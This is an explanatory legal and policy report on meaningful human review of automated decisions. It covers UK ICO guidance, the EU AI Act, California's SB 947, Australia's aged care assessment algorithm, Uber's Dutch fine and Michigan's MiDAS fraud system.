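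### The British criteria

In Britain, the safeguards for automated decisions apply unless a person was meaningfully involved. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance of 31 March, explains what meaningful involvement takes. The person should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
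- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- weigh the data and other factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the cases nobody picks get no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement. The organisation should keep a record of how the person was involved.

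The ICO gives examples of human review that passes and review that fails. In one that passes, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a personnel manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. A recruiter also passes by going through every candidate's score and answers, with the option of consulting the CVs. A bank fails if its software sets credit limits from customers' spending and repayment history, and staff look at a case only when the customer objects. A hiring manager who glances at the "red" candidates before rejecting them also fails.

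The guidance is lenient in accepting the manager's review in the lateness example. The manager looks at the clock's data, but the example doesn't mention asking the employee, who may have agreed a later start with a supervisor. The last criterion covers the data behind the decision, but it may not cover facts the system never had, and those facts are often the reason to have a human check. The final guidance would be stronger if it required the reviewer to look beyond the system's data whenever relevant facts are likely to be missing.

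An Austrian court considered a broader range of evidence. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, lists the factors that persuaded the court that decisions were not solely automated. They included training advisers to make independent assessments, routine human scrutiny of results, record keeping, and discussing the outcome with the person concerned. That discussion can bring out the agreed later start.

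The record matters because a high rate of agreement proves little, as the Spanish police figures showed. Data Protection Report (2019) explained that the ICO was already concerned about reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. An entry such as "Hospital letter covers days 5 to 44, payroll entry matches her employer" takes a minute to write and shows what the officer looked at, which "reviewed" does not.

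The guidance is apparently still a draft. Consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO is also working towards a statutory code. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a call for evidence on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to inform that code.

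A British organisation that fails the test has not necessarily broken the law. It can carry on if it provides the safeguards, though tighter conditions apply if it uses sensitive data such as health records. Shoosmiths observes that this weakens the old incentive to build a real human check into the process. Some organisations will probably drop the check instead of improving it. That may be better where the check was a formality, because people then at least get the right to contest an openly automated decision.

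Failure can cost far more in the EU. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without properly informing them or providing adequate human review. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), suspected fraud or low customer ratings could lead to suspension, and persistently low ratings to permanent deactivation. The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. The case covers 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber says it will appeal.

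### How many minutes does each case get?

The ICO's criteria cover when the check happens but not how long it should take. Staffing levels largely determine in advance how much time an officer can spend on each file.

Suppose the agency that runs Denise's rent supplement gets 900 recommendations a day. It has six officers, each with six hours a day for casework, or 2,160 minutes between them. That leaves 2.4 minutes per claim. A proper check takes 12 minutes: three to read the form, two to match the payroll record, four for letters and the law, and three to write reasons. The agency has these choices:

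| Plan | Time per claim | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 900 with current staff | 2.4 minutes | 6 |
| Check all 900 properly | 12 minutes | 30 |
| Check the 150 late claims properly and share out the remaining time | 12 minutes for the late claims, 29 seconds for the other 750 | 6 |

Better training doesn't change these figures. An officer who has full authority and understands the software very well still has 2.4 minutes, or 1.6 if claims rise by half. If the agency employed 30 officers before it bought the system, it probably justified the purchase by the 24 salaries it would save, and those 24 officers would have supplied most of the checking time.

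The last plan is the most sensible of the three for an agency that can't hire. Late claims involve discretion, so they need an officer's judgement most. But nobody can assess a claim in 29 seconds, so the agency should treat the other 750 as automated decisions and provide the safeguards.

The ICO found the same problem in recruitment. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying on scores when there were many applications. Inside Privacy reports that the findings came from voluntary engagement with more than 30 employers. A regulator could start by dividing the staff minutes available by the number of cases. A legal minimum time per case would be too crude, because some cases are simple, but an agency that claims to check everything should be able to explain an average of 2.4 minutes.

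### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act splits responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider either builds them into the product or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the overseer to:

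- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work.

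The duty to make checkers aware of automation bias looks weak in light of the experiments. Recruiters and bankers who had read a warning that a system might lead them to discriminate still followed an unfair system as readily as a fair one. A training course can easily make people aware of the bias, but that doesn't give them a reason to doubt a particular score.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think using the system as instructed creates a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six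 months. It also has duties to inform workers and other people affected.

"Support" is the word most likely to include giving the reviewer enough time. An employer that gives a recruiter ten seconds per application has arguably not supported her, but Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so this is open to dispute. The logs could help to settle it by showing that a file stayed open for ten seconds, but they would not show what the recruiter thought about it.

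An overseer also can't understand a system's limits if the supplier doesn't know them. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on how to apply the Act to recruitment software built on another company's language model. The provider of the recruitment software must show that the whole product complies, but may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The employer then has even less information, so a recruiter with full authority to reject a score may have no way to find out what tends to make such scores wrong.

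None of these duties applies yet. Those for listed uses such as hiring, credit and benefits were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

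### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output for that decision if it cannot corroborate the output or if the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

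The statute gives examples of supporting information, including managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses, but the reviewer doesn't have to use any of them. The text also permits corroboration with "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output".

Suppose a warehouse expects packers to handle 100 items an hour. Over two weeks, one packer handles 6,400 items in 80 hours, and the system recommends dismissal because the average is only 80. The reviewer checks the scan log and gets the same average. But the conveyor belt stood still for 16 of those hours, which the log doesn't record, and the packer averaged 100 items an hour in the other 64. A supervisor could have told the reviewer about the stoppage, but the statute doesn't clearly require the reviewer to ask.

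SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) makes this objection, saying that the reviewer checks the machine's work using the machine's own numbers. The blog compares the new rule with Amazon's defence of its warehouse in Baltimore. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon later replied that supervisors could override it. The warehouse, which had roughly 2,500 workers, dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in just over a year. We can't infer how many of those cases a supervisor examined from the fact that supervisors could override the system.

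Checking the same data can still reveal that the log belongs to another worker, or that the program counted an approved absence as idle time. It doesn't help when the data are accurate but leave out the reason for them, which is probably common in disputes about productivity.

The legislature had considered a stricter version. *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 23 June, describes a bill that required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and also covered independent contractors and the deactivation of their accounts. The enacted duties concern employees and mention only discipline and termination, so they may well not protect drivers like Uber's.

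The bill's supporters, led by the California Federation of Labor Unions, argued that employers already let software manage people with no human involved. They cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder in which 60 per cent of managers used AI for critical decisions such as raises and dismissals, and 20 per cent of those, or 12 per cent of all managers, let it decide alone. Even if the survey exaggerates, requiring a person to open the log is better than having no human check at all. Business groups answered that the bill would burden employers of every size, expose them to costly litigation and discourage tools that could reduce bias. The enacted text weakens the complaint about burden, because a reviewer can use data the employer already holds.

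The statute is stricter about proof. In a civil or administrative case, once someone has shown that the employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer without a record of the check will find that difficult. But only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a penalty of $500 per violation and possibly damages in court. Earlier versions of the bill would have let workers sue, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

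### Must an official ask how the tool works?

English public law offers a different way to challenge a careless check. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, bases it on *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*, a 1976 House of Lords decision. A newly elected council in Tameside wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to go ahead with the comprehensive schools its predecessor had agreed to.

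Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not informed himself adequately, because he knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq argues that the same duty applies when an official relies on AI. If a tool materially influences the decision, reasonable inquiries should cover the tool's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far these inquiries must go depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the tool. The argument matters most when an official really considered the case, because the data protection safeguards for solely automated decisions don't apply then.

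In Denise's case, ordinary inquiries would establish when she was in hospital. Inquiries about the tool would cover whether anyone had tested it on late claims and how often it had wrongly recommended refusing people who were ill. An officer can't find that out in 2.4 minutes, so the agency would have to test the tool and tell its staff the results. The officer's discretion over late claims strengthens the case for testing the tool and sharing the results, because the Court of Appeal held in 2019 that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

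Browne Jacobson, a law firm that advises councils, also applies the duty to the data behind a tool. A council that can't explain where the tool's key inputs came from, or how good they are, may struggle to defend the decision. Asking this about the income figures in Robodebt would have exposed the averaging.

The obstacle is that courts rarely intervene. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate. A court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because once an official depends on a tool, the tool's reliability becomes central to a rational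 decision. Courts would find Huq's approach easier to adopt, but Craig's doubt is justified, because an agency that had run one modest test might satisfy the existing standard even if a better test would have revealed serious errors.

### A gate or a switch

These rules also differ in where they place the person in relation to the process. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person who must act for any decision to be issued from one who can intervene from outside while the process runs by default. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch.

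Suppose the rent supplement system proposes 900 decisions on a day when every officer is off sick. If an officer has to approve each decision, no letters go out. If letters go out at five o'clock unless an officer vetoes them, all 900 go out. The two arrangements may look alike on an ordinary day, when an officer is reading cases on a screen. But when no officer is there, requiring approval delays Denise's money, while relying on a veto may mean she gets a refusal that nobody has read.

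| Rule | Must a person act before each decision takes effect? | What else does it require? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Regulators expect authority and competence, not a token gesture |
| ICO draft guidance | Yes, or the organisation must provide safeguards | Assessment of every case, and a record |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Generally no, except for remote biometric identification | Training, support, and the power to override or stop the system |
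| SB 947 | Yes, if the output is the primary basis for discipline or dismissal | Corroboration, possibly from the same data |
| Tameside duty, as Huq applies it | No particular position | Reasonable inquiries about the case and the tool |

Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared overseer who can stop the system can protect people better than a reviewer who approves every decision. They are right about that reviewer, but the two EU laws they contrast differ less in practice than they suggest. They read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person to be present and Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring that person to be effective, but regulators already interpret Article 22 to require someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The power to stop the system also does little for someone whose case the overseer never reviews.

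One person can have both roles, which Baum and Laux regard as a problem for designers to solve. An officer who approves claims all day is part of the process she is supposed to oversee. She sees Denise's file and then the next one, so she may never notice that the system recommends refusing nearly everyone who claims late while in hospital. Baum and Laux suggest having a separate person look for patterns across cases. That person would also be well placed to make the inquiries about reliability that Huq has in mind, and to tell the officers which recommendations deserve the full 12 minutes.

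## What happens when the machine's answer is final?

The officer who handles Denise's claim can reject the system's recommendation, though she rarely has time to think about it. Australia's aged care assessors may spend up to three hours on someone with complex needs, but an algorithm then sets that person's level of home-care funding. Since 1 November 2025, nobody involved in the assessment has had the power to replace the algorithm's result.

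The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital application for assessing older people who want government-funded care. In most of the systems covered so far, software collects or scores information and a person then judges it, at least in principle. With the IAT, a trained person gathers the facts and the software makes the decision.

### From interview to funding level

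The federal programme Support at Home pays for services such as help with showering, so that older people can stay in their homes. An assessor visits or phones the applicant and enters the answers in the IAT. The tool includes 11 clinically validated tests of memory, mobility, depression and other matters, and the assessor uses those that apply. The algorithm then assigns one of eight levels of ongoing funding, places the person in a separate entry-level programme, or finds them ineligible for ongoing home support.

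Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three stages in the calculation. The algorithm starts with what the person can do, then accounts for how well their existing help meets their needs, and finally adds "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of similar people. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two stages but omit the regression equations used in the third, which are formulas that estimate from past data how much each factor matters.

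The order of the stages may put people with dementia at a disadvantage. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee from the official who monitors the aged care system, argues that the algorithm gives too much weight to physical independence at the start. A man with dementia may be physically able to shower and dress himself but need supervision to do it safely. The algorithm may place him on track for a low level before it takes his dementia into account. The Inspector-General relies mainly on media coverage and on what families and providers have told her office, so her evidence shows how such errors can arise but not how common they are.

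The assessor may know that this man left the stove on twice last week. If none of the set questions covers this, the assessor can type it into a free text field, but the algorithm doesn't use those fields. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, department official Julia Atkinson told a Senate hearing that feeding the free text into the algorithm was "not practical". She said it helps the assessor write a support plan, which recommends services to the person. That is useful, but the plan can only divide up the money he gets.

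A separate algorithm decides how urgently the person needs a place, by adding up points:

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Urgently needs ongoing home support | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander person | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
| Has waited more than six months and lives in a rural or remote area | 1 |

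Five points make a case urgent, four make it high priority, two or three make it medium, and the rest are standard. A woman with dementia who lives alone and urgently needs help gets four points, so her case is high priority, not "urgent". To get a fifth point, she would also have to be at risk of losing her home, for example, or have spent six months waiting in a remote town. An urgent case should get care within a month, while the estimated wait is six to seven months for medium cases and seven to eight for standard ones.

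On 31 December 2025, only 129 of the 131,366 people in the queue, about one in a thousand, were classed as urgent. This snapshot makes urgent cases look rarer than they are, because they should leave the queue fastest. But of the places the government released in the following three months, only 1 per cent went to urgent cases and 4.4 per cent to high-priority ones.

The tool had repeatedly failed to reflect the urgency of motor neurone disease, which can disable people within months, so in June 2026 the government amended the Rules to give anyone with that diagnosis five points. This was a quick and sensible fix, but because the system has no override, people with another fast-moving illness may have to wait for an amendment of their own.

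### How the override disappeared

In 2022, the department tested an early version with actors playing the applicants, and assessors could override the result. In 2023, it ran a three-month national trial and used the 22,002 assessments collected to build the algorithm.

Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the data from that trial, mainly to assess whether they were good enough to build a system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker, and it thought it prudent to run any such system for a time before letting it affect funding. Taylor Fry also found that assessors had hardly used the cognition tests during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important. That gap is a concern given the complaint about dementia, though the department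 has collected far more data since.

Greg Pugh, another department official, told the Senate hearing that the government decided to remove the override while preparing its 2024–25 budget. Assessors seem to have found out much later. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early departmental guidance had promised them an override. HelloCare (2026) reports that Lynda Henderson, a consultant in the tool's design group, called the system that went live a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions.

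The department prepared a revised manual for release on 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began. Assessors could still override the algorithm to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The override function stayed in the software, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the organisations that do the assessments. It made no exception for First Nations applicants, but advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests.

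Officials explained in their talking points that the restriction has a legal basis, because the Rules define each level so precisely that nobody can recommend or approve a different one. This explains why assessors have to accept the algorithm's answer, but it doesn't justify the restriction, because the government made the Rules.

It is hard to say who makes the decision. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) lists funding levels for ongoing home support among its automated decisions, but each assessment also goes to a delegate, an official with legal authority to approve it. Atkinson described the delegate as a "check and balance" who makes sure the assessor has filled in the tool properly. In her account, the delegate's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the data accurately represent the person.

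That check can catch a wrong answer on the form. But if every answer is correct and the funding level is still plainly too low, the delegate can't change it. When Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the delegate was, Atkinson's reply covered only wrong answers on the form.

### The department's defence

The department says the old system gave assessors too much discretion. People with similar clinical needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of home-care packages at the highest of the four levels then available, but up to 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Recipients also accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funds, which the department takes as a sign that some people were getting more than they needed.

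These figures suggest a problem but don't measure its size. Some of the variation could reflect differences in people's health, and some of the money could have gone unspent because recipients couldn't find a provider. The department is probably still right that assessors differed, since experts in most fields differ when they exercise discretion.

An algorithm removes these differences only if assessors enter the same answers for the same person. About 24 per cent of IAT assessments take place by phone. Many assessors have told the Inspector-General that older people understate how much help they need, which is harder to notice without seeing them move around the kitchen. Two people with the same needs could therefore be placed at different levels because only one was assessed in person. An assessor who thinks a result is too low also has a reason to go back and choose answers that raise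 it. If only some assessors do this, results will again be inconsistent, and the inconsistency will be harder to detect.

The department's better argument is that funds are limited. Most overrides would probably raise someone's level, since few applicants complain about getting too much. The same budget would then cover fewer people, and others would wait longer. An assessor in someone's living room naturally thinks about that person and not about the 100,191 people who were in the queue on 31 March 2026. But the government could limit this effect without making the algorithm's answer final, by requiring written reasons for overrides, comparing override rates between organisations, or setting aside a fixed sum for overrides.

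Whether an override would make the results more accurate depends on how often the algorithm is wrong and how well assessors can tell, and nobody has published either figure. Department officials could not tell the Senate how many times delegates had challenged a result. In Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts point out that there are no studies of how well integrated assessments predict the services people go on to need. They add that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines the tests. The errors could compound, but they could also cancel out, and only a study of the final results would show which happens.

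An assessor has seen or spoken to the applicant and knows everything in the free text fields, so they could probably correct at least some errors that nobody could find by checking the form. This kind of knowledge mattered in Allegheny County, where screeners corrected a faulty tool because they had heard the call.

### What 989 requests for review reveal

Applicants who disagree with a decision can ask the department to reconsider it within 28 days of receiving the notice. Between November 2025 and early June 2026, 989 people did so, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. That is almost six times as many in about seven months, or roughly ten times as many per month. Liao gives the outcomes for the requests the department had finalised:

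| Outcome by early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Finalised, outcome not given | 65 |
| Not yet finalised | 383 |
| Total | 989 |

The department changed 22 per cent of the decisions in the 606 requests it had finalised. Among the 224 requests with a known ruling for or against the applicant, it changed 59 per cent. The second figure is a better measure of an applicant's chances once a reviewer looks at the substance, though some of the withdrawn requests may have been weak. At the earlier Senate hearing, the department had reported changing the decision in 24 of 181 finalised reviews, or 13 per cent, so the share rose as it worked through the requests.

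These percentages don't measure the algorithm's error rate. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong decision, which raises the share of decisions changed. But someone who is frail, has dementia or lives alone may accept a wrong level because contesting it is too hard. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If they kept up that pace, fewer than 1 per cent of applicants asked for a review, and we can infer little about the rest from those requests.

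The rise in requests is also hard to interpret because the law, the funding levels and the tool all changed at about the same time, and critical press coverage may have encouraged people to complain. But removing the override would by itself send more cases to review, because applicants now have to write to the department about mistakes that an assessor could previously have fixed the same day.

A review may not help everyone whose funding is too low. A reviewer can find that an answer on the form was wrong and reach a different result. But if the answers were right and the formula undervalued them, the reviewer, like the delegate, seems unable to change the level, because the Rules prescribe it.

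### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the January plan

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose guide advises agencies to be careful about automating discretion, investigated the tool and published its report on 26 October 2026. It found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how assessment answers lead to a result.

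The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt. One called for a way to seek review, explanations in plain language, and publication of the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. In October 2025, an official wrote in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be right. Unlike with many machine-learning systems, someone who has the equations can work out how they produce a result, but people outside the department did not have them. On 6 October 2026, three weeks before the report came out, the department published information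 about the algorithm that sets funding levels. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

The finding of unreasonable administration is about how the department runs and explains the system. The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The finding would stand even if the algorithm turned out to be fairly accurate, and it doesn't prove that most people who complain are right.

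In response, the department cited the 22,000 assessments in the 2023 trial and the more than 200,000 in 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Liao reports evidence given at a Senate hearing that nobody trialled the algorithm before its launch. The two accounts are compatible, because the department tested the questions and collected a great deal of data, which is different from testing whether the finished algorithm gives people suitable funding when nobody can overrule it.

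The Ombudsman wants a law that lets delegates substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its escalation process for complex cases. Under that process, assessors can change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still sets the funding.

The Senate had already voted for something similar. On 2 July 2026 it passed a bill from Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care. The bill would:

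- let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result when their clinical judgement says it is wrong;
- require decision notices to explain how the tool was used;
- give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm got it wrong.

The bill also needed the approval of the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* accuses the government of blocking it there. The bill had evidently not become law by late October, since the Ombudsman found that assessors still had no authority to replace a decision. People with Disability Australia reports in *PWDA welcomes Senate rejection of automated aged care assessments* that the Senate went further on 19 August and backed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool. Such a motion doesn't bind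 the government. According to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, a Senate committee then called in an interim report for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, and found that flawed scoring causes severe delays in care.

The government prefers a narrower change. On the day the bill passed the Senate, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, announced a plan to let assessment organisations refer cases to the head of the department when the tool has not captured a person's needs. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, welcomed the plan and said it would cover both funding levels and priority where the result was "clearly incorrect". The government expects reviews in exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of that year.

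The bill and the government's January plan differ mainly in who can change the algorithm's result and when. The bill would let the assessor who met the applicant change the result before it took effect, while the plan would require the assessor to persuade someone in Canberra that the case was exceptional. That takes time and will probably discourage assessors from referring results that are wrong by only a level or two. The Inspector-General thinks the plan falls well short of a human override and wants assessors to have one by the end of 2026. The bill is the better proposal if the department records every override and checks a sample. Those records would also provide evidence about the algorithm's accuracy, which the department, its critics and the Ombudsman all lack.

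### Uber's deactivated drivers

The €824.99 million Dutch fine against Uber was for software that could cut drivers off from work over suspected fraud or low ratings. Some of these cutoffs were only temporary.

Even a temporary suspension stops a driver's earnings at once. If a driver who makes €150 a day spends ten days waiting for Uber to clear a false suspicion of fraud, the driver loses €1,500. Human review would then restore the account, but the driver would recover the lost earnings only if the company also paid compensation.

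Software that only averages star ratings can calculate correctly and still reach a result that a person who read the complaints would probably reject. For example, a platform might remove drivers whose average over their last 100 rated trips falls below 4.6 stars. A driver with 89 five-star ratings and 11 one-star ratings averages 4.56 and would lose the account. But if two of the one-star ratings came from passengers complaining about a road closure, excluding them would raise the average to 4.63 and the driver would stay.

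Uber had faced this objection before. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved in the decisions, but the court held that Uber had not shown their involvement was much more than symbolic. The courts could still reduce or annul the new fine on appeal.

A separate Dutch class action challenges Uber's use of software to set fares and allocate rides. Human review is a much less practical remedy for these decisions. One decision may change a driver's pay by only a euro or two, and nobody could examine each one before the passenger gets into the car. Over a year, though, a small bias in thousands of fares could cost a driver more than a short suspension would. Finding such a bias requires looking at the formula and the pattern of payments.

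### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS find people guilty of fraud without any human involvement. MiDAS compared claimants' records with those of their employers. When the records differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using after finding work. If no answer arrived within ten days, the system could issue a finding that the claimant had deliberately lied. It also sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, much as Robodebt did with annual pay.

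The agency could demand the benefits back and add a fine of four times the amount, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. It collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later re-examined 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. Robert Charette reported in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that in a fuller count of 40,195 automated findings, 85 per cent were wrong. In another 22,589 cases, where a person had played some part, the error rate was lower but still very high, at 44 per cent. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so human involvement may not explain the whole gap.

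The lawsuits continued for years after MiDAS stopped making such findings alone in 2015. In a 2017 federal settlement, the agency agreed to review the findings. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process, and the state agreed later that year to pay $20 million.

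### Who could have stopped an error?

In each of these cases, someone had the facts that would have exposed a wrong result but could do little with them at the time.

| System | Who was likely to have the missing facts? | What could they do before the result took effect? | What could they do afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Assessment Tool | Assessor and applicant | Correct the answers on the form | Applicant can request a review within 28 days |
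| Uber's deactivations | Driver | Very little, without proper information or adequate human review | Complain to Uber or a regulator |
| MiDAS | Claimant | Answer the questionnaire within ten days, if they saw it | Appeal, if they saw the notice |

The Australian system has the best-informed people of the three. A trained assessor has talked to the applicant, sometimes for hours, and a second official checks the file before the result goes out. Giving these officials the power to change the result would cost little, since the government already pays for their time. Uber and Michigan would have had to hire or reassign staff to get the same protection.

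The Australian errors are also easier to miss than those in Michigan. Someone the state accuses of fraud knows whether the accusation is true, but an 84-year-old who gets level 3 funding has no obvious way to know that she should have got level 5, especially if she can't see how the algorithm reached its answer.

Michigan could return the money it had wrongly taken, though a refund doesn't undo an eviction or bankruptcy. Inadequate care funding is harder to put right, because by the time a reviewer raises it, the person may have given up the home where they were supposed to receive care. The Inspector-General has heard of people whose funding fell so far below their needs that they saw no option but to move into residential care.

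## Which decisions may be left to a machine?

The home-care algorithm's answer is final because the Australian government wrote rules that leave officials no choice. Most powers that agencies would like to automate come from statutes that give them to an official, on the assumption that a person will use them. An agency may lack the legal authority to hand such a power to software. If the power involves discretion, exercising it through a program that applies fixed criteria may also be unlawful.

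### Powers that belong to a person

Suppose the statute behind Denise's rent supplement allows "the secretary" of the department to accept a late claim in special circumstances. The secretary will never see her file. Courts have long accepted that staff can act in the name of the head of a department, and many statutes let the head delegate powers formally. But in both cases another person makes the decision. A program holds no office, and in the Pintarich case two Australian judges held that a decision requires a mental process.

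In Australia, a system that makes administrative decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority, according to the *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which the Office of Parliamentary Counsel wrote for agencies that want a bill drafted. Legislation usually gives this authority through a clause that treats the computer's output as the decision of a named office-holder.

The 46 federal statutes that already authorise automation cover social security, migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' benefits, among other areas. According to the Attorney-General's Department, some only authorise automation, while others also include safeguards. The royal commission on Robodebt criticised this piecemeal approach, and the government promised to consider a single framework. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission for the Human Technology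 Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) complained in May that the government had published nothing on the subject since its consultation in late 2024.

An agency doesn't generally need a statute to use software that only helps an official, for example by doing a calculation or recommending an outcome. This makes sense if the official really decides. But an agency without authority to automate can have an officer approve each recommendation in 29 seconds and claim that a person made every decision.

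### When fixed criteria become unlawful

Express authority doesn't necessarily solve the problem of discretion. An official who has discretion must be prepared to use it. Public lawyers say an official who applies a rigid rule instead has "fettered" that discretion.

The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The government could give grants for new industrial equipment, but refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that an authority with many applications to process may adopt a rule as long as it will still "listen to anyone with something new to say".

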